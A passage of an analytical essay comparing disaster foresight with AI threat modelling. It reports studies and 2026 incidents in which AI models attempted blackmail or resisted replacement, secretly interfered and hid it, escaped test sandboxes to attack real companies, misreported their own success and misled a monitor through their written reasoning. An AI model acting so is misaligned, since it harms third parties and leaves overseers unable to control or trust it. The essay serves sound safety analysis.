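| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Engineers who had studied Davis-Besse | Emergency cooling, which the operators cut back |
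| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol | A second O-ring that NASA knew might not work |
| Concorde, 2000 | Engineers knew that burst tyres could puncture tanks, but not that a tank could burst outwards | Stronger tyres and inspections, but nothing under the wing |
| Toulouse, 2001 | Specialists who knew of earlier explosions | Plans for a fire, but not for an explosion |
| 11 September 2001 | Aviation analysts who had listed suicide hijackings in 1999 | Procedures for hijackers who wanted to negotiate |
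| Buncefield, 2005 | Anyone who had studied the seven earlier explosions | Barriers against overfilling, but not against a vapour cloud |
| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO's analysts | Defences against smaller tsunamis |

In eight of the nine cases, someone knew at least in outline how the disaster could happen, and Concorde is a partial exception. These cases contradict the claim that disasters that still happen despite precautions do so in ways nobody had imagined. Pearl Harbor, Toulouse, 11 September, Buncefield and Fukushima fit fairly well with a weaker claim, that such disasters happen in ways the people in charge thought too unlikely to guard against. In the Tenerife, Three Mile Island and Challenger disasters, a known danger got past barriers meant to stop it.

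Among thousands of engineers and officials, someone will have described almost any accident in broad terms. It would be more useful to ask whether a person with the power to act had received a specific warning than whether anyone foresaw the disaster. TEPCO's managers had received such a warning before the Fukushima accident, but the top NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch had not.

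The table also leaves out failures that nobody had foreseen but that a general barrier stopped, because they never became disasters.

### What a fair test would need

All nine disasters are famous, perhaps because they were bizarre or because someone had ignored a warning. A fair test would start from a complete set, such as every accident above a certain cost in one industry over twenty years.

As with DyPASI, the method for finding missed scenarios, a study of how many disasters were foreseen would need lists that analysts wrote before the accidents, and a count of the listed scenarios that never happened. Researchers would have to decide in advance how closely an accident must match a scenario, because one as broad as "loss of cooling" would match nearly every reactor accident, while one as specific as "a 15.5-metre tsunami on a Friday afternoon" would match only one.

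Finally, they would have to compare systems with strong and weak barriers. If guarding works as claimed, obscure paths should cause a larger share of accidents in systems whose obvious paths are better guarded. If managers mostly ignore warnings, accidents should keep following the listed paths, especially those that are expensive to guard.

Safety reports for industrial sites provide some of the necessary lists of possible accidents. But Paltrinieri and colleagues chose accidents such as Buncefield and Toulouse because the reports had missed them, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often such reports foresee the accidents that happen.

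Nuclear risk assessments come closer to a fair test, because analysts publish both the paths they consider and their estimated frequencies. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years in total, and cores had melted in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the estimated rate, the chance of three or more such accidents was about 4 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the study examined only two American plants. Minarick and Kukielka used precursors to estimate a much higher rate, between once in 220 and once in 590 years of operation. Even the lower rate implies about 25 accidents by 2011, so it was too pessimistic for later reactors, perhaps because the industry made changes after Three Mile Island.

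Whether analysts had listed the right paths to disaster depends on how specifically one describes them. The 1975 study found small leaks to be a more important route to a melted core than the large pipe breaks that designers worried about most, and Three Mile Island began with a small leak. A large American assessment in 1990 ranked a complete loss of power among the leading dangers at some plants, two decades before a tsunami caused such a loss at Fukushima. But according to NAIIC, Japanese plans for severe accidents considered only causes inside the plant, such as operator error, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

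## Contrived tests and real incidents in AI

Nuclear analysts can compare their lists of accident paths with thousands of combined years of reactor operation. People who test AI models had few serious incidents to compare their scenarios with until 2026, when models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. By then, researchers had argued for a year about whether the best-known test scenario was too contrived to be useful.

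### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. An AI agent is a model that can act on its own, for example by sending emails, and a misaligned model acts against what its developers or users intend. In the main scenario, the researchers gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company and the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

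The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Blackmail still occurred when the researchers removed the assigned goal and left only the threat of replacement. They had deliberately given the models few milder options, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

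In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. Recognising a test may have made the model behave better. However, the researchers did not choose which runs the model would call a test, so whatever led it to say so may also have made blackmail less likely. A model's statements about its situation also may not reliably show what drives its behaviour.

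### Why a low score is hard to read

Newer models do much better on these tests. In May 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped attempting blackmail and had perfect scores on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests.

Anthropic did not consider Haiku 4.5's results representative of how the model would behave in similar real situations, because it showed clear signs of recognising the test in all three core scenarios. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this explanation from the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model.

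Suppose a newer model had the same tendencies as Claude Opus 4 but said in every run that it was being tested. It would attempt blackmail in 6.5 per cent of runs and would have about a one in four chance of making no attempt in 20 runs. Its score would look excellent even if it attempted blackmail more than half the time when it believed the situation was real.

Publishing a test can also spoil it, because descriptions of it may end up in later models' training data. A model might then learn how to respond to this executive and this affair without becoming any less likely to use blackmail elsewhere. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on the risks of contamination and "Goodharting", which means improving a measure without improving the thing it measures. Anthropic's researchers have considered keeping more realistic tests private for this reason.

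Recent models often treat audits as tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Scores were high in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

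It is not obvious whether contrived tests make models look safer or more dangerous than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose substantially improved its performance, and telling it an incorrect purpose substantially worsened it. A model that recognises a test but misjudges its purpose may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

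### The dispute over contrived scenarios

The blogger nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, criticised the blackmail experiment soon after Anthropic published it. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, replied on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. He agreed that the scenario involved an "unnatural confluence of events" and that the researchers had tried to remove every compromise. But he described the experiment as an existence proof, meaning that one situation, however odd, was enough to show that models could do something as bad as blackmail without any instruction to misbehave, even though their developers had trained them not to.

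Hubinger also saw the experiment as a step towards finding the most realistic scenario in which a model still fails. Researchers have very fictional scenarios in which models misbehave and very realistic ones in which they do not, and they hope to find it by searching between these extremes. He invited critics to look for better scenarios.

Nostalgebraist wrote three new versions of the scenario. The company was now replacing Claude Opus 4 with an OpenAI model in one product feature, a change that real companies make all the time. The timetable was no longer rushed, and the employees behaved more professionally. One version left out the affair.

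In 30 runs, ten of each version, nostalgebraist found only one case of blackmail, though one or two subtle attempts may have gone unnoticed. Claude accepted the change without trying to subvert it in only about half the runs. In others it told colleagues about the affair or invented technical reasons why the change was unsafe. Its written reasoning almost always described the replacement as something like death. Nostalgebraist found these results more alarming than the original one, because it was easier to imagine a company giving Claude similar emails.

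Nostalgebraist then deleted a clause in the model's standing instructions that asked it to analyse what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". In ten runs of one rewritten version without the clause, Claude showed no sign of trying to preserve itself and tried to help the change succeed. If it had still resisted in half of such runs, the chance of seeing no resistance in ten would have been about one in a thousand. The clause therefore had a large effect in the rewritten version, but it does not fully explain the blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario, because deleting it there did not eliminate the behaviour.

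Nostalgebraist also explained that the main objection had never been a lack of realism. The experiment lacked a threat model, which would need an argument with four steps:

1. Some situation X happens in reality.
2. The model then receives messages similar to those in the test.
3. The model responds as it did in the test.
4. Its response makes situation X worse in some obvious way.

The scenario in the blackmail experiment was so strange, according to nostalgebraist, that it was hard to say what a real equivalent would be, or whether the model's behaviour would be wrong there.

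Hubinger and nostalgebraist were largely answering different questions. The experiment provides evidence about the third step, which is enough for an existence proof. Estimating risk requires evidence about all four steps, because a 96 per cent chance of blackmail in a situation that never arises adds no risk. Hubinger is right that the result exposed a gap in the models' training, but it cannot show how likely blackmail is in practice, as nostalgebraist argued.

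Another defence of contrived tests, made on LessWrong, applies the claim about guarding to AI models. Developers train models to behave well in ordinary situations, so the serious failures that remain may occur only in unusual ones. This is a good reason to test models in many strange situations. But nostalgebraist's runs suggest that the original scenario was stranger than it needed to be, since a more ordinary one still produced misbehaviour about half the time.

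*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, a fictional AI laboratory was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, in one run.

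These figures do not rank the models reliably. The researchers had developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and other models might fail in a different version. With only 20 runs, a model that secretly interfered 10 per cent of the time would also have about a 12 per cent chance of never doing so. In 12 of its runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show what effect the suspicion had.

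The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised similar doubts about a scenario in which Claude defied a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive and helped an employee blow the whistle. The lead researcher replied that the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

### Six runs in 141,006

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The hack was coordinated and lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators.

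The news led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six were runs of the same test and reached the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

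All six runs were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a designated machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to complete its exercise against a fictional company. It then went online and found a real company with nearly the same name, attacked it, and downloaded user records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the registry removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched for it elsewhere, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. The model stopped when it recognised a real company.

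The incidents needed several conditions to hold together, but most of them came from the way Anthropic and Irregular had set up the tests.

| Condition | Incidents | Shared cause or separate? |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment had a working internet connection | All three | Shared: a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular |
| The prompt stated that there was no internet access | All three | Shared: the same misunderstanding |
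| The prompt set no limits on where to look | All three | Shared: the design of the exercises |
| The safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models were off | All three | Shared: a deliberate choice, so that testers could measure the models' full abilities |
| Nobody noticed in time to stop the runs | All three | Shared: too little monitoring and checking |
| The model failed against its intended target or lost contact with it | Opus 4.7 and the research model | Separate: a difficult exercise in one case, an automatic shutdown in the other |
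| The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Opus 4.7 | Separate: an unlucky choice of name |
| A document in the exercise pointed to the public software registry | Mythos 5 | Separate: a detail of that exercise |

It is especially misleading to count the open connection and the prompt that denied it as independent coincidences. Anthropic wrote the prompt believing that the environment was sealed, so the same misunderstanding made the prompt false and left the connection unnoticed. The false prompt also made the connection more dangerous, because it gave the models a reason to treat any system they reached as part of the exercise. Multiplying separate probabilities for the two would repeat the mistake of counting the Tenerife bomb several times.

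The matching company name was closer to pure chance, but two of the three incidents happened without it.

The figure of one in 23,500 is an average over all the runs Anthropic reviewed. The rate may have been much higher in environments with an open connection and much lower elsewhere. A tester who picked 20 runs at random would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of including any of the six.

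The earliest of these runs took place in April, but nobody noticed the open connection for months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions either. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to check that an environment is sealed and that the exercise can be solved, and to monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that may turn out to be false.

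### From a faulty set-up to faulty reasoning

In its first explanation, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to believe that everything they reached was simulated.

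By the end of August, Anthropic had added two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a much longer analysis published in September, it called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It also acknowledged that in July it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed, based on what Claude wrote.

The analysis added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine. This brought the total to seven runs. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

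The evidence of bias was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

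Correcting the mistake did not reliably change what the model did. Researchers re-ran the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of re-runs, the same as without the signs. Telling it unambiguously that the connection led to the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

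Reminders of the exercise's limits also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs when a reminder was the last thing it had received, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The other models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It acted against the company in about 69 per cent of unaltered re-runs, in 23 per cent when researchers added a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator directly prohibited it. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

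The research model had seemed the most reassuring of the three in July because it had stopped without prompting. But when researchers re-ran the incident from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so its restraint may have been partly luck. When they gave it a way to abandon a broken exercise without penalty, however, it gave up in every re-run that started shortly after it lost its target.

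These re-runs have limits because researchers edited the records and often simulated what happened next. Anthropic was also investigating its own models, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

A separate incident weakens the purely operational explanation. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not have been the cause.

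Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. They still suggest that the situation in the Mythos 5 incident (nostalgebraist's first step) was rare, but that harmful behaviour (the third step) was common once the model was in it.

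In every run with severe harm, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. By contrast, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved much less in the blackmail experiment when it stated that it was in a test. This may be because a test in an office suggests that someone is checking for misconduct, while a test in a hacking exercise can seem to give permission to attack. The models were right that Anthropic's replica was fake, which makes the result hard to apply to real systems. In the original incident, however, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the situation was fake.

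The same conclusion could also disable monitoring, another barrier. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation can therefore fail for the same reason as the model, which is a common-cause failure.

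Anthropic's earlier choice between two versions of Mythos 5 may have left the model more prone to these failures. Anthropic had trained one version with exercises that rewarded it for respecting boundaries, and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

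### Unintended actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required payment or a special token, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

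Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A list of prohibited actions will inevitably leave some out, just as a list of accident scenarios will.

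Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later. Anthropic described most of the cases in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Unlike a rule against sending tips to the police, switching off access also protects against actions nobody has listed.

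### What the earlier tests anticipated

The 2026 incidents resembled the blackmail experiment only in broad terms. In both, a model met an obstacle, did serious harm nobody had asked for, and wrote out its reasons. But the obstacle in the experiment was a plan to replace the model, while in the incidents it was usually a difficult or impossible task. Anthropic found no blackmail, no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents.

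Some feared behaviours have appeared outside contrived tests. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun. After a volunteer rejected the agent's contribution to a software project, it published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This is a real case of attempted coercion, though the agent was reacting to the rejection of its code and not to a threat to shut it down.

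Deception in ordinary work is better documented. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 per cent of them, or roughly 170 sessions, the agent severely misrepresented its success, for example by deleting a test it could not convert and then reporting the whole set as converted. Severe evasion of monitoring was about as common. The sessions came from one public collection and from the research organisation's own users, so rates may differ for other users.

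Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the behaviour behind its incidents. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had recklessly searched for user credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. But Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. The company had spent months strengthening its security, but admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

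Part of the reason was a judgment about plausibility. Anthropic noted that an exercise containing only fictional targets may seem low-risk. The risk is low only while the exercise is sealed. As at Buncefield, people knew about the main elements of the accident but had not prepared for how those elements would combine.

The first incident would look contrived as a test. A model would have to spend hours failing to break into a fictional company, discover an internet connection that its instructions said it didn't have, and find a real company with nearly the same name. A reviewer might reasonably object to the similar names, but a broader version of the scenario doesn't need them. In that version, someone leaves a hacking exercise connected to the internet and the model attacks a real system. It requires a common kind of configuration error and a tendency that Anthropic had already observed,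 and a tester could have tried it safely on a simulated internet. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests.

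## How AI threat models should weigh plausibility

Anthropic's hacking exercises seemed low-risk because their targets were fictional. AI developers make similar judgments when they decide which dangers to study, and some publish the criteria they use.

### Plausibility tests at OpenAI and in the EU

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five tests for the dangers the company tracks most closely. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without advanced AI. It must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must be able to measure the AI abilities that would make it possible. The harm must also be "plausible", which requires only that someone can identify a causal pathway from the AI to the harm.

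This test of plausibility is lenient because it sets no minimum probability, so a scenario could need ten coincidences and still pass. The requirement that a danger be measurable probably excludes more scenarios, although how easily researchers can measure a danger has little to do with how likely it is. OpenAI puts some dangers that fail the tests into "Research Categories", which it studies but tracks less closely. These include a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and its tendency to undermine its own safeguards.

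The framework also warns that a model able to get past sandboxes (sealed test environments) or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework.

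The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and covers the developers of the most advanced models. Under its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers write scenarios for each large-scale risk they identify, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Developers can choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, provided both are "appropriate". An estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

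The code also addresses problems that hazard analysts have met elsewhere. Developers must judge whether the total risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk, so they cannot ignore a large risk by splitting it into small ones. They must add a safety margin for possible errors, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold.

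### Anthropic's pathways and ratings

Anthropic publishes risk reports built around a list of pathways to catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but "not completely negligible". They found several kinds of sabotage about equally unlikely. Anthropic's stress-testing team and the outside evaluator METR agreed with the rating, though they doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

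In April 2026, Anthropic listed six pathways for its model Claude Mythos Preview:

1. The model quietly does poor work across much of the company's safety research.
2. It sabotages particular safety projects.
3. It hides weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to use.
4. It corrupts the data used to train future models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and operates there.
6. It runs inside Anthropic's systems without permission.

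On each pathway, the model must attempt something harmful and succeed. Anthropic assessed these two conditions separately and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also considered unusual situations that both provoke a rare kind of misbehaviour and give the model a good opportunity to do damage, which it expected to be "rare, but possible". How rare they are depends on whether the two conditions have a common cause. The hacking exercises that went wrong in 2026 were such a cause, because they encouraged models to attack and gave them a route to real systems.

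The report of August 2026 added two pathways, in which a model undermines research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the report divides the total expected harm into three parts: harm from naturally arising misalignment along the eight listed pathways, harm from natural misalignment in some other way, and harm from misalignment that someone creates deliberately. Giving unlisted pathways a separate part is better than leaving them out. But the post describes the argument that this part is small as unsatisfying, because it amounts to Anthropic having tried hard to think of pathways and found no more.

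The August report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, points out that cyberattacks accounted for more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else, even though they had no threat model or rating of their own.

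Doubt about the argument behind a rating is a sensible reason to raise the rating. Suppose an argument puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,700, almost six times the original estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

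Verbal ratings make such revisions hard to check. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined another "very low" rating, which Anthropic gave in February 2026 to the risk of its models automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the rating.

### Chains of premises and layers of safeguards

Philosophers have argued for years over how to combine the probabilities of the steps leading to an AI catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith set out six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

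| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems do seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
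| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. Small adjustments to the individual figures can change the product this much because their effects multiply. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures raises the product to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent.

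Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied to arguments of this kind that there are many routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power themselves, so a catastrophe in which people use AI to seize power would add to the total. Some of the premises can also come true in many ways. The fourth, for example, is true if any developer's system causes the damage. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one did so would be 64 per cent. Someone who pictures only one company's system when judging that premise will therefore give too low a figure, and it is fair to call that specific error a multiple-stage fallacy.

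In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. A scientific barrier might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is 6.25 per cent.

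Grossi objects that these layers are not independent. The objection matters a great deal for the arithmetic. Suppose there is an even chance that developers end up in a fierce race. In a race each safeguard fails 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise it fails 20 per cent of the time. Each still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is now

½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 20.6 per cent,

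more than three times the independent figure. Nearly all of this comes from the fierce race, much as most accidents at a plant may happen on its bad days.

Dependence between safeguards can also make humanity safer, because a frightening failure to control one AI system might persuade governments to ban the next. Suppose the first safeguard had a 50 per cent chance of failing, and the next three had chances of 40, 30 and 20 per cent, each given that the earlier ones had failed. All four would then fail only 1.2 per cent of the time. Grossi's objection is therefore a reason to ask what the safeguards have in common before choosing the figures.

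People who distrust long arguments for catastrophe should be equally wary of long arguments that someone will prevent it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes one such argument in Anthropic's August report: a model trying to cause harm would probably try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. If each step is 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all four hold is only about 66 per cent.

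### The case against using such probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates like these as a basis for policy. In a 2024 essay, they considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to estimate it from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but there is no comparable set of past AI catastrophes. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes using the laws of motion, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which they think looks more rigorous than it is when expressed as a number. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at judging very rare events.

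In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when people do not know whether its true probability is zero. They prefer policies that reduce this uncertainty or make society more resilient, because such policies are useful under many views of the future.

Their criticism is persuasive against figures such as Carlsmith's 5 per cent, which can change almost sevenfold with modest adjustments. It is weaker against estimates of single steps. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI models sometimes attack real systems during tests, and researchers can re-run those incidents and count how often each model attacks. People who write threat models must still choose between precautions when they cannot estimate the total risk. Four rules can help them choose using comparisons and counts, which are usually easier to defend than a probability of catastrophe.

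### Compare scenarios with each other

An assessor should compare a strange scenario with other ways in which a catastrophe could happen, and not with an ordinary day. If scenarios A and B would each cause a catastrophe C, then

P(A given C) / P(B given C) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose scenario A has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a year and scenario B has a one in 100,000 chance. Both sound absurd, but once a catastrophe has happened, A is ten times as likely as B to have caused it. Any improbable condition that both need, such as a model with exceptional abilities, cancels out of the comparison, so the assessor can concentrate on where the two differ.

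The comparison must concern the harm people want to prevent, because the most common cause of accidents may not be the most common cause of catastrophes. It also depends on accurate estimates. Before the Buncefield explosion, regulators compared a vapour cloud with a pool fire, but they underestimated the cloud. The comparison isn't enough to decide how much to spend in total, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

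### Guard the step that scenarios share

Many scenarios that look different pass through the same step, and a barrier there works against all of them. Suppose a developer has listed 40 scenarios, each with a one in 2,000 chance of happening in a year. No single scenario seems worth much effort, but one of the 40 would happen about once every 50 years. If 30 of them require a test environment with an open internet connection, a control that stops 95 per cent of those 30 would remove more than 70 per cent of the total risk.

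OpenAI's changes in August 2026 mostly follow this pattern. OpenAI strengthened the barriers around environments that run code written by models, and designed its networks so that a single breach would not give access to the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. These measures can help without staff having to guess why a model might try to leave.

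The danger is that everyone comes to rely on the shared barrier, as Anthropic did with the configuration of its test environments. A second barrier should therefore fail for different reasons from the first. The blocked step must also be one that the scenarios need, because a capable model that finds one connection closed may look for another.

### Leave room for unlisted paths

Threat modelers should set aside some probability, and some money, for paths that nobody has listed. The experiments with pruned fault trees suggest that people who set this share by intuition will make it too small.

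The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method that gives a better starting point. It estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a company has recorded 40 incidents and six kinds have occurred only once, the chance is about 15 per cent. The estimate depends on how finely the company divides incidents into kinds. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, but new models change them, so the true chance may well be higher. The method also counts small and large incidents equally.

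The money should go to measures that work whichever pathway an incident follows, such as the ability to stop a model quickly, records that let investigators reconstruct what it did, and outside reviewers who did not help write the list. A developer can also test its lists by recording which incidents followed a listed pathway and which did not. This will give it the evidence on past accuracy that the EU's safety margin calls for.

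### Treat a scenario as an example of a class

It is better to ask what class a story belongs to, using the broadest description that still leads to the harm, because arguing over whether that particular story will come true is usually a waste of time. Testers might describe the blackmail experiment as "a model blackmails an executive to avoid replacement", as "a model resists replacement", or as "a model does serious harm that nobody asked for when something stands in its way". The hacking incidents of 2026 fit the last description but not the first.

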